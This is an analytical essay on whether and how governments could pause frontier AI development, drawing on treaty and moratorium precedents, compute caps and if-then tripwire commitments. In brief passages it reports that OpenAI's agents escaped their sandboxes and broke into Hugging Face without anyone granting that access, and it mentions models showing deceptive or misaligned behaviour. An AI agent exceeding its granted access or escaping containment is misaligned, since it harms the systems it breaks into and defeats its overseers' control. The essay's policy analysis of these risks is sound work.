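In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that in most of his scenarios people should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. The usual American figures for the value of a life imply that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. According to Stanford GSB (2026), the average recommended spending over ten million simulations was slightly more than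 8 per cent of GDP. Jones compares this with the roughly 4 per cent of GDP that the United States gave up to slow Covid, which killed about 0.3 per cent of those infected. Any of these sums would pay for verification several times over, but Jones's calculation assumes that the money makes AI safer.

### Compute overhang

During a halt on training, companies could still buy chips and researchers could still find better methods. When the halt ended, developers could use the accumulated chips and methods in one very large training run. This accumulated capacity is called a compute overhang.

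The computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If the amount available for a single run kept growing at that rate through a two-year halt, the next run could be 16 times as large as the last. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, effective computing power would be 144 times as large. Without the halt, people would have seen several weaker models in between and could have learned from their failures.

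Governments could limit the jump by raising the ceiling in steps, for example by letting the maximum size of training runs double every six months. The hardwired pause would also limit it, since few training chips would be left. Both remedies work only if the halt ends in an orderly way. If it collapsed because one country cheated, the others would probably use every chip they had. An overhang is therefore most dangerous when an agreement that left training chips in place breaks down.

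There is little evidence from other fields. AI Impacts, a research group, asked whether other technologies had shown a similar overhang and answered "No." A reader objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

In Gan's model, catching up quickly could be safer. A 12-month pause at the start of his scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing, because the company resumes with more chips and spends less time at each dangerous level. But Gan assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous however fast it happens. People who worry about an overhang believe sudden gains are more dangerous, so his result doesn't address their concern.

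### Driving the work underground

Bostrom warns that developers could continue in secret or move to countries that refuse to join. That would leave AI development to the people least willing to follow rules. If a halt exempted national security, the work might move into the military, where fewer outsiders could see it and commanders would have more interest in destructive uses.

A country could agree to a halt and then break it, as happened with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

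An AI halt with inspectors would be harder to evade at the frontier, because a secret project would need so many chips. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Few governments, let alone criminal groups, could hide a frontier project. Evasion is a more serious worry with smaller projects that can make progress through better methods, and it is also a serious worry with a national halt, since a company could move abroad.

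### Safety research without stronger models

Safety researchers may need stronger models to study and to use as assistants. If so, they might learn less from several years of a halt at today's level than from a few months with a more advanced system. This is the main reason Bostrom wants to pause late.

Researchers would still have today's frontier models, which they are far from understanding. Whether an early pause is better depends on how useful research on these models would be for later systems, and Gan's model gives some idea of how much this matters. He uses the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, with its 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The company can pause once, for 12 months, and use its research computing power for safety during the pause.

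If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, the company should pause at once, which cuts the risk to 15 per cent. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the company should wait about nine months before pausing. These conditions favour Bostrom's view, but waiting still lowers the risk by only three percentage points, from 30 per cent with an immediate pause to 27 per cent.

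Waiting too long is much worse. Three-quarters of the danger in Gan's full-speed scenario comes in the last three months. In his basic case, a pause that begins after month 16.7 increases the risk, because the company already has a dangerous model that can cause a catastrophe during the pause. An official trying to start the pause at the best moment would have to recognise that moment as it happened.

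Apart from the small gain from catching up quickly, these benefits depend on safety research succeeding. If it produces nothing, a constant cap on the share of computing power used to improve AI models increases the risk in Gan's model, because people live longer with each risky system. Rules that reserve most computing power for customers and safety research would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. The numbers come from guesses, but any long slowdown could have this problem if it didn't help anyone make AI models safer.

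### Who controls the controllers?

A body that could inspect every large data centre and forbid research would have great power. Bostrom fears that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. A government could use the same monitoring to spy on its critics or favour its own military projects.

The risk that a halt would concentrate power depends on how much inspectors have to watch. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years without gaining control over governments, but it mainly keeps track of nuclear material. Inspectors who watched only chip factories and large data centres would have a similar job. A ban on research would require far more intrusive monitoring. Continuing the race could also concentrate power, since a company or government that controlled the first ASI might have more power than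 any inspectorate.

### The temporary ban that stays

Bostrom also describes how a short halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares officials who keep putting off the launch to a swimmer who keeps saying he will get into the cold water in a minute. Healthy, middle-aged officials risk little by waiting, and when they retire, others of the same age will replace them.

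Past bans have lasted from a few years to several decades. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted that pause in December 2017 after drawing up a review process. Its 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land lasted more than fifty years, even though aircraft improved a great deal in that time.

Under the break-even rule, even a small chance that a halt becomes permanent matters. With p at 10 per cent and d at 1 per cent, a temporary halt had to lower the risk by 0.9 percentage points to break even. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the halt is never lifted, and life without ASI is worth only a small fraction of life after success with it, the halt has to lower the risk by more than 5 percentage points. Someone who is content with the world as it is would worry much less about a permanent halt.

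Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks that if the United States and China were level in AI, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

He adds that pausing too early could discredit later pauses, and so could warnings that aren't followed by a disaster. The record so far is mildly reassuring, since more than 1,200 people signed the industry's own appeal in 2026 even though developers had ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause and no catastrophe had followed.

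### Resilience instead of restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of the reasoning behind a halt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform society because businesses had to reorganise around it. They expect AI to take decades too, however fast the models improve, and doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept.

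They want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. An AI model asked to write an email often has no information about whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster, so they would put many defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and better-protected computers. They also favour incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They think that restricting AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure, and that a society relying on such restrictions would be unprepared when they failed.

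Their argument is strong when applied to harms that society can survive. Better security at Hugging Face would have helped whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent, and even if ASI were fifty years away. Supporters of a halt could back nearly all these measures too.

The two sides disagree about failures that nobody can reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to test AI systems in less important roles before trusting them with power, which would give people time to notice problems. That is a reasonable account of how a bank or a hospital adopts software, but it doesn't cover agents that gain access nobody gave them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company took nine days to find out that they were responsible.

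## Is there time to build the institutions first?

Governments usually move slowly, and anyone who wants them to restrict frontier AI has to take that into account. The five arrangements in the table took between three and seventeen years to come into force. The last column shows when an AI agreement would take effect if governments started work in January 2027 and kept the same pace.

| Arrangement | Work began | In force | Time taken | Same pace from January 2027 |
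|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months | April 2030 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | May 1981 | January 1989 | 7 years 7 months | August 2034 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | October 1963 | 8 years 5 months | June 2035 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months | June 2038 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month | February 2044 |

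The start dates are partly a matter of judgement. The US National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* dates the first test ban talks to May 1955. *The NPT at 50* (Kimball, 2018) traces the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, to a resolution that Ireland proposed at the UN in October 1958. But the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* shows that the United States didn't submit its first draft treaty until August 1965. Counted from that draft, the NPT took about four and a half years. The ozone and chemical weapons counts begin when international bodies set up working groups, years after people first raised the problem.

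OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before an agreement could be reached at any of these speeds. If artificial general intelligence arrives around 2047, the superforecasters' median date, even negotiations as slow as those on chemical weapons would finish three years beforehand.

A law can also be in force for years before its main duties apply. Companies were due to follow the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The second date is more than seven years after the European Commission proposed the law.

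### What negotiators did quickly

Negotiators spent most of the eight years before the test ban arguing over inspectors, whom the Americans and British wanted on Soviet soil and the Soviet government refused to admit. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty signed* recounts that the three sides seemed close to a deal in 1960, until the downing of an American spy plane over the Soviet Union ended the talks. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then frightened both superpowers into trying again. The last round began in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and produced an agreed text in ten days, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The treaty took effect 87 days after that round began.

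The negotiators managed this partly by banning only the explosions that other countries could detect from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect. The UN adopted a ban on all tests in September 1996, but by August 2026 it still wasn't in force because nine of the states that must ratify it had not done so, EBSCO notes.

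Negotiators on AI could make a similar trade. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run, would mainly affect sites large enough for satellites to spot. Governments could agree on it without first settling who may read whose trade secrets. The drawback would also be similar, because AI developers would continue their work below the ceiling, as the superpowers continued their tests underground.

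Agreements with thorough verification are rarer and usually slower. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. It finds only two major such agreements in other fields since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have abandoned.

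The Washington Naval Treaty shows that rivals can limit weapons they haven't built yet. Delegates met in November 1921 and signed in February 1922. They capped the displacement and guns of future warships, which is why Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the treaty relevant to a cap on training runs. Navies responded by building cruisers up to the permitted size. Developers under a compute cap would probably expand their training runs to the limit too.

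### Three moratoria

Scientists and governments have stopped risky work much faster than they have written treaties about it.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. No law backed the request, but Berg later said that laboratories everywhere had respected it. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with graded precautions. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than many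 had feared.

Berg and his colleagues therefore halted first and designed the rules later, which took just under two years. But the field was small, its leading researchers wanted the pause, and most of them depended on public grants. Hardly anyone was making money from the technology yet. Genentech, the first big company to do so, was founded two months before the guidelines came out. The scientists could also resume quickly because they had developed weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. AI researchers have no containment method as reliable. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped their sandboxes.

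The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 without signing an agreement. Each had just finished a series of tests, so the pause did little to slow its weapons designers at first. Atmospheric tests were also hard to hide, and the public could see a reason to end them. In 1959, people found radioactive deposits in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

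The informal halt lasted less than three years, as Salem Press notes. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and two months later it exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. A test series that big takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers had almost certainly started preparing it while their diplomats were still negotiating. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, up from 116 in 1958.

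That burst resembles the compute overhang that critics of an AI pause worry about. With AI, rivals might also take longer to notice than they did in 1961, because a training run doesn't shake the ground or leave fallout.

The third moratorium covered gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. In the summer of 2014, staff at US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and others found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more easily spread through the air between mammals. The NIH halted 21 projects and later let about ten continue. Some of these adapted the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test treatments, work that nobody had really wanted to stop. A special review process replaced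 the pause in December 2017 but didn't settle the argument, and President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025.

The US government could act within months of the accidents because it was paying for the work. Its pause did not bind privately funded laboratories or foreign ones. Frontier AI companies raise their own money, so the government would need a law or an emergency power to pause their work. Withholding federal contracts would be a much weaker threat to companies that earn most of their revenue from other customers.

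### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but don't know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time they do know, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

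The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act contained no special rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Once companies had to prepare for the law, dozens of them asked for a delay. The technical standards they needed were also late, which gave the EU a good reason to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems.

A short timeline makes the dilemma worse because both difficulties can occur at once. Companies have invested so much in data centres that powerful interests already oppose a halt, yet nobody knows where the danger begins.

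Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. That counts against building ASI soon, since a loss of control might be impossible to correct, and also against a halt that would be hard to lift.

### Four answers

Governments could halt AI development now and design the details later, or build the ability to halt it and use that ability when a warning sign appears. They could also start with national rules or wait for better evidence. The table shows what each option would need and how it could fail. "Short" means AI automates its own research by about 2028, and "long" means this takes decades.

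| Answer | What it needs, and by when | How it fails if timelines are short | How it fails if timelines are long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | An American order within months, and Chinese agreement soon after | Crude rules miss hidden chips or better methods | Years of lost benefits, and less support for a later halt |
| Halt on a trigger | Tests, legal powers and inspectors by the end of 2027 | The preparations are late, or leaders ignore the trigger | Tests and thresholds become obsolete |
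| National rules first | An American law in 2027, and talks with China before the American lead runs out | Other countries never join | Companies move to places with weaker rules |
| Wait for evidence | Incident reporting and independent testing now | The first convincing evidence is an irreversible disaster | Companies become too powerful to regulate |

Scher and colleagues at MIRI favour halting early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Waiting also lets more chips spread around the world, and governments may start building secret data centres in the meantime. These arguments are strongest if danger is near. If a halt had begun in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one, safety researchers would have lost the chance to study several generations of models that did not cause a catastrophe.

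The crude American pause that the AI Futures Project describes could take effect long before any treaty, though the group thinks preparing first would make the rules cheaper and more effective. An American order would also not stop companies in China or elsewhere.

Finke would write "design later" into a treaty that imposes a compute cap at the start and postpones the conditions for relaxing it. The ozone negotiators worked in the opposite order, agreeing on research in the Vienna Convention of 1985 and leaving the binding cuts to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that. Under his treaty, a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. Negotiators would not have to argue at the outset about what counts as solving alignment, but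 governments would have to accept a cap before they knew what would end it.

### If this, then that

The second answer relies on if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes their form: if a model has capability X (the "tripwire"), safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if they aren't ready.

For weapons of mass destruction, for example, the tripwire might be a model whose advice would give a malicious person with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise, more than a 10 per cent chance of building and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal them. If it couldn't meet both conditions, it shouldn't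 even keep the model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six abilities that might deserve commitments like this.

As with the waiting period, people who disagree about timelines could accept such a commitment. Someone who doesn't expect the dangerous ability until 2050 would expect the commitment to require little more than regular testing before then.

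The commitments have not developed as their supporters hoped. In Carnegie Endowment's 2024 timetable, voluntary promises would come first, then industry standards and outside audits. Regulation based on tested practices could follow "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", which is about now. Companies published the promises, and California and the EU now require the largest developers to have safety frameworks. But none of the main laws automatically stops training when a model crosses a tripwire, and Anthropic has withdrawn its pledge to pause. Carnegie Endowment had warned that if progress was fast, nobody should assume the commitments would be mature enough to contain the danger.

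It also suggested that early, voluntary commitments include an escape clause allowing a company to stop following its own rules if a less careful rival was close to building something more capable. Anthropic's revised policy works in much the same way. The clause is reasonable for a company acting alone, but in a close race every company could invoke it at once.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty under which large training runs could continue unless government AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. If they did, member countries would have to ensure that development of the model paused. The institutes would test models during training, set the compute threshold for large runs and adjust it as methods improved. The treaty would have to include the United States and China, and would ideally cover military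 models too.

Its weakest point is that the institutes would have to be convinced that a model's risk was acceptable, yet Britain's own institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe. Institutes might therefore approve nothing or almost everything, depending on how strict they were. Governments would also need inspectors and legal powers ready in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls these arrangements a "Compute Pause Button" and proposes basing them on a limit on training compute.

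### National rules, or more evidence

The AI Futures Project now favors starting with American rules and extending them to other countries as early as possible, although the international agreement comes first in its story *AI 2040*. Scher and colleagues also describe a way to build their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions as political support grows.

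The ozone treaties are a good precedent. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. By 1986, American manufacturers supported international limits, partly because they expected further restrictions at home and wanted foreign rivals to face them too. An American law that slowed OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise lead them to lobby for a deal with China. But the manufacturers had years to change their minds, whereas American AI companies lead their Chinese rivals by about seven months on current estimates.

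Governments that prefer to wait for evidence still need to collect it. The newsletter Transformer discusses a proposal from a group of well-known researchers, who want a blueprint that matches possible events, such as a specific harm or a new ability in a model, to policies that governments might adopt in response. A government could write that blueprint now and pass no restrictions until one of the events occurred. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public may demand action only after AI has caused concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents. Without such reports, a government that waited for evidence might never hear about it.

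Building the institutions first requires the least sacrifice if superintelligence is decades away. If it is two years away, the success of this approach depends on whether early accidents are bad enough to persuade people to act but mild enough to survive.

### Laws that expire

A government that waits may end up legislating in a panic. Choussat and Khoja argue that mild early intervention would prevent massive overreach later, because sudden threats leave governments with only emergency measures. The usual protection against bad emergency law is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it.

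Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Britain passed its Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020, with a two-year limit and a parliamentary review every six months. Most of the temporary powers lapsed in 2022, when people could see that the emergency was fading. There was no such clear sign with terrorism, and the danger from AI would probably be just as hard to declare over.

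What matters most in a treaty is what happens if the parties disagree about whether to continue it. MIRI's proposed halt continues until the United States and China both agree to end it, or one withdraws. Finke's treaty would end after five years unless the parties accepted the new conditions or agreed on a two-year extension. This expiry protects people from a permanent ban, but it could also restart the race when the two governments trust each other least.

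Finke acknowledges another disadvantage of a fixed end date. Companies that expect a cap to lapse can spend its last year preparing for much larger training runs, and they know when to lobby against renewal. If the cap rose in small steps instead, they would gain less by waiting.

Fixed terms in earlier treaties have led to different outcomes. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was renewed once and has now expired. Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed set out the conditions under which its purpose would be achieved and the whole agreement would end.

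Governments also want to be able to leave early. The test ban let a country withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Finke recommends four months for AI, about as long as the fastest large data centre expansion so far took. He wants members to have time to respond if a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to catch up. MIRI's 12-month notice period would give the remaining members more warning of a departure, but it would bind a departing member for longer while an outsider raced ahead.

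An expiring law is safer if its scope is narrow. The scientists' letter of 1974 covered two kinds of experiment, and the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. An emergency AI law could likewise specify the size of training run it covers. It could also require officials to publish their reasons, let companies appeal quickly to a court, and forbid the use of inspection data for anything other than enforcing the law.

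### Would anyone recognise the trigger?

Halting on a trigger requires someone to notice it in time to act. In the AI Futures Project's example, eighteen months separate fully automated coding from AI that dominates top experts. Suppose automated coding is the trigger, evaluators take two months to confirm it, the United States and China take six more to agree on a halt, and inspectors take another four to start work. The halt then begins twelve months after the trigger, six months before the far more dangerous system arrives. If the evaluators start six months late, the halt begins just as that system arrives.

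If the governments have already agreed that a confirmed trigger starts the halt automatically, and inspectors are in place, only the two months of testing remain. The evaluators could then start more than a year late and still be in time. Besides saving money, preparation makes it much less dangerous for evaluators to be slow or hesitant.

Even a good test can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. It might answer every biology question but still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial with novices. By the time such a trial ends, the model may be out of date. The Carnegie Endowment suggests acting when simpler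 tests show that a model is getting close to the tripwire, which gives up some certainty to gain time.

More tripwires make it less likely that everyone misses the danger, but they also produce more false alarms. If governments adopted six tripwires, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be 1 − 0.95^6, or 26 per cent. If every false alarm led to a halt, the public would soon stop supporting halts. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in 2019, when it delayed the full release of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

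People can also recognise that a trigger has been met and carry on anyway. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers to imagine the commitments they might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have since done this, so companies should pause now. Anyone choosing triggers in hindsight can pick ones that have already been met, which weakens the argument. But the post still shows how easily people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them.

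Under OpenAI's framework, as the Carnegie Endowment described it in 2024, the company would not develop a model further if its risk was still "critical" after safeguards. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the critical level for hacking. OpenAI began releasing it two days later with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. The company had recognized in time that the model had reached the critical level, but whether the safeguards were good enough remained in dispute. OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, made that decision itself.
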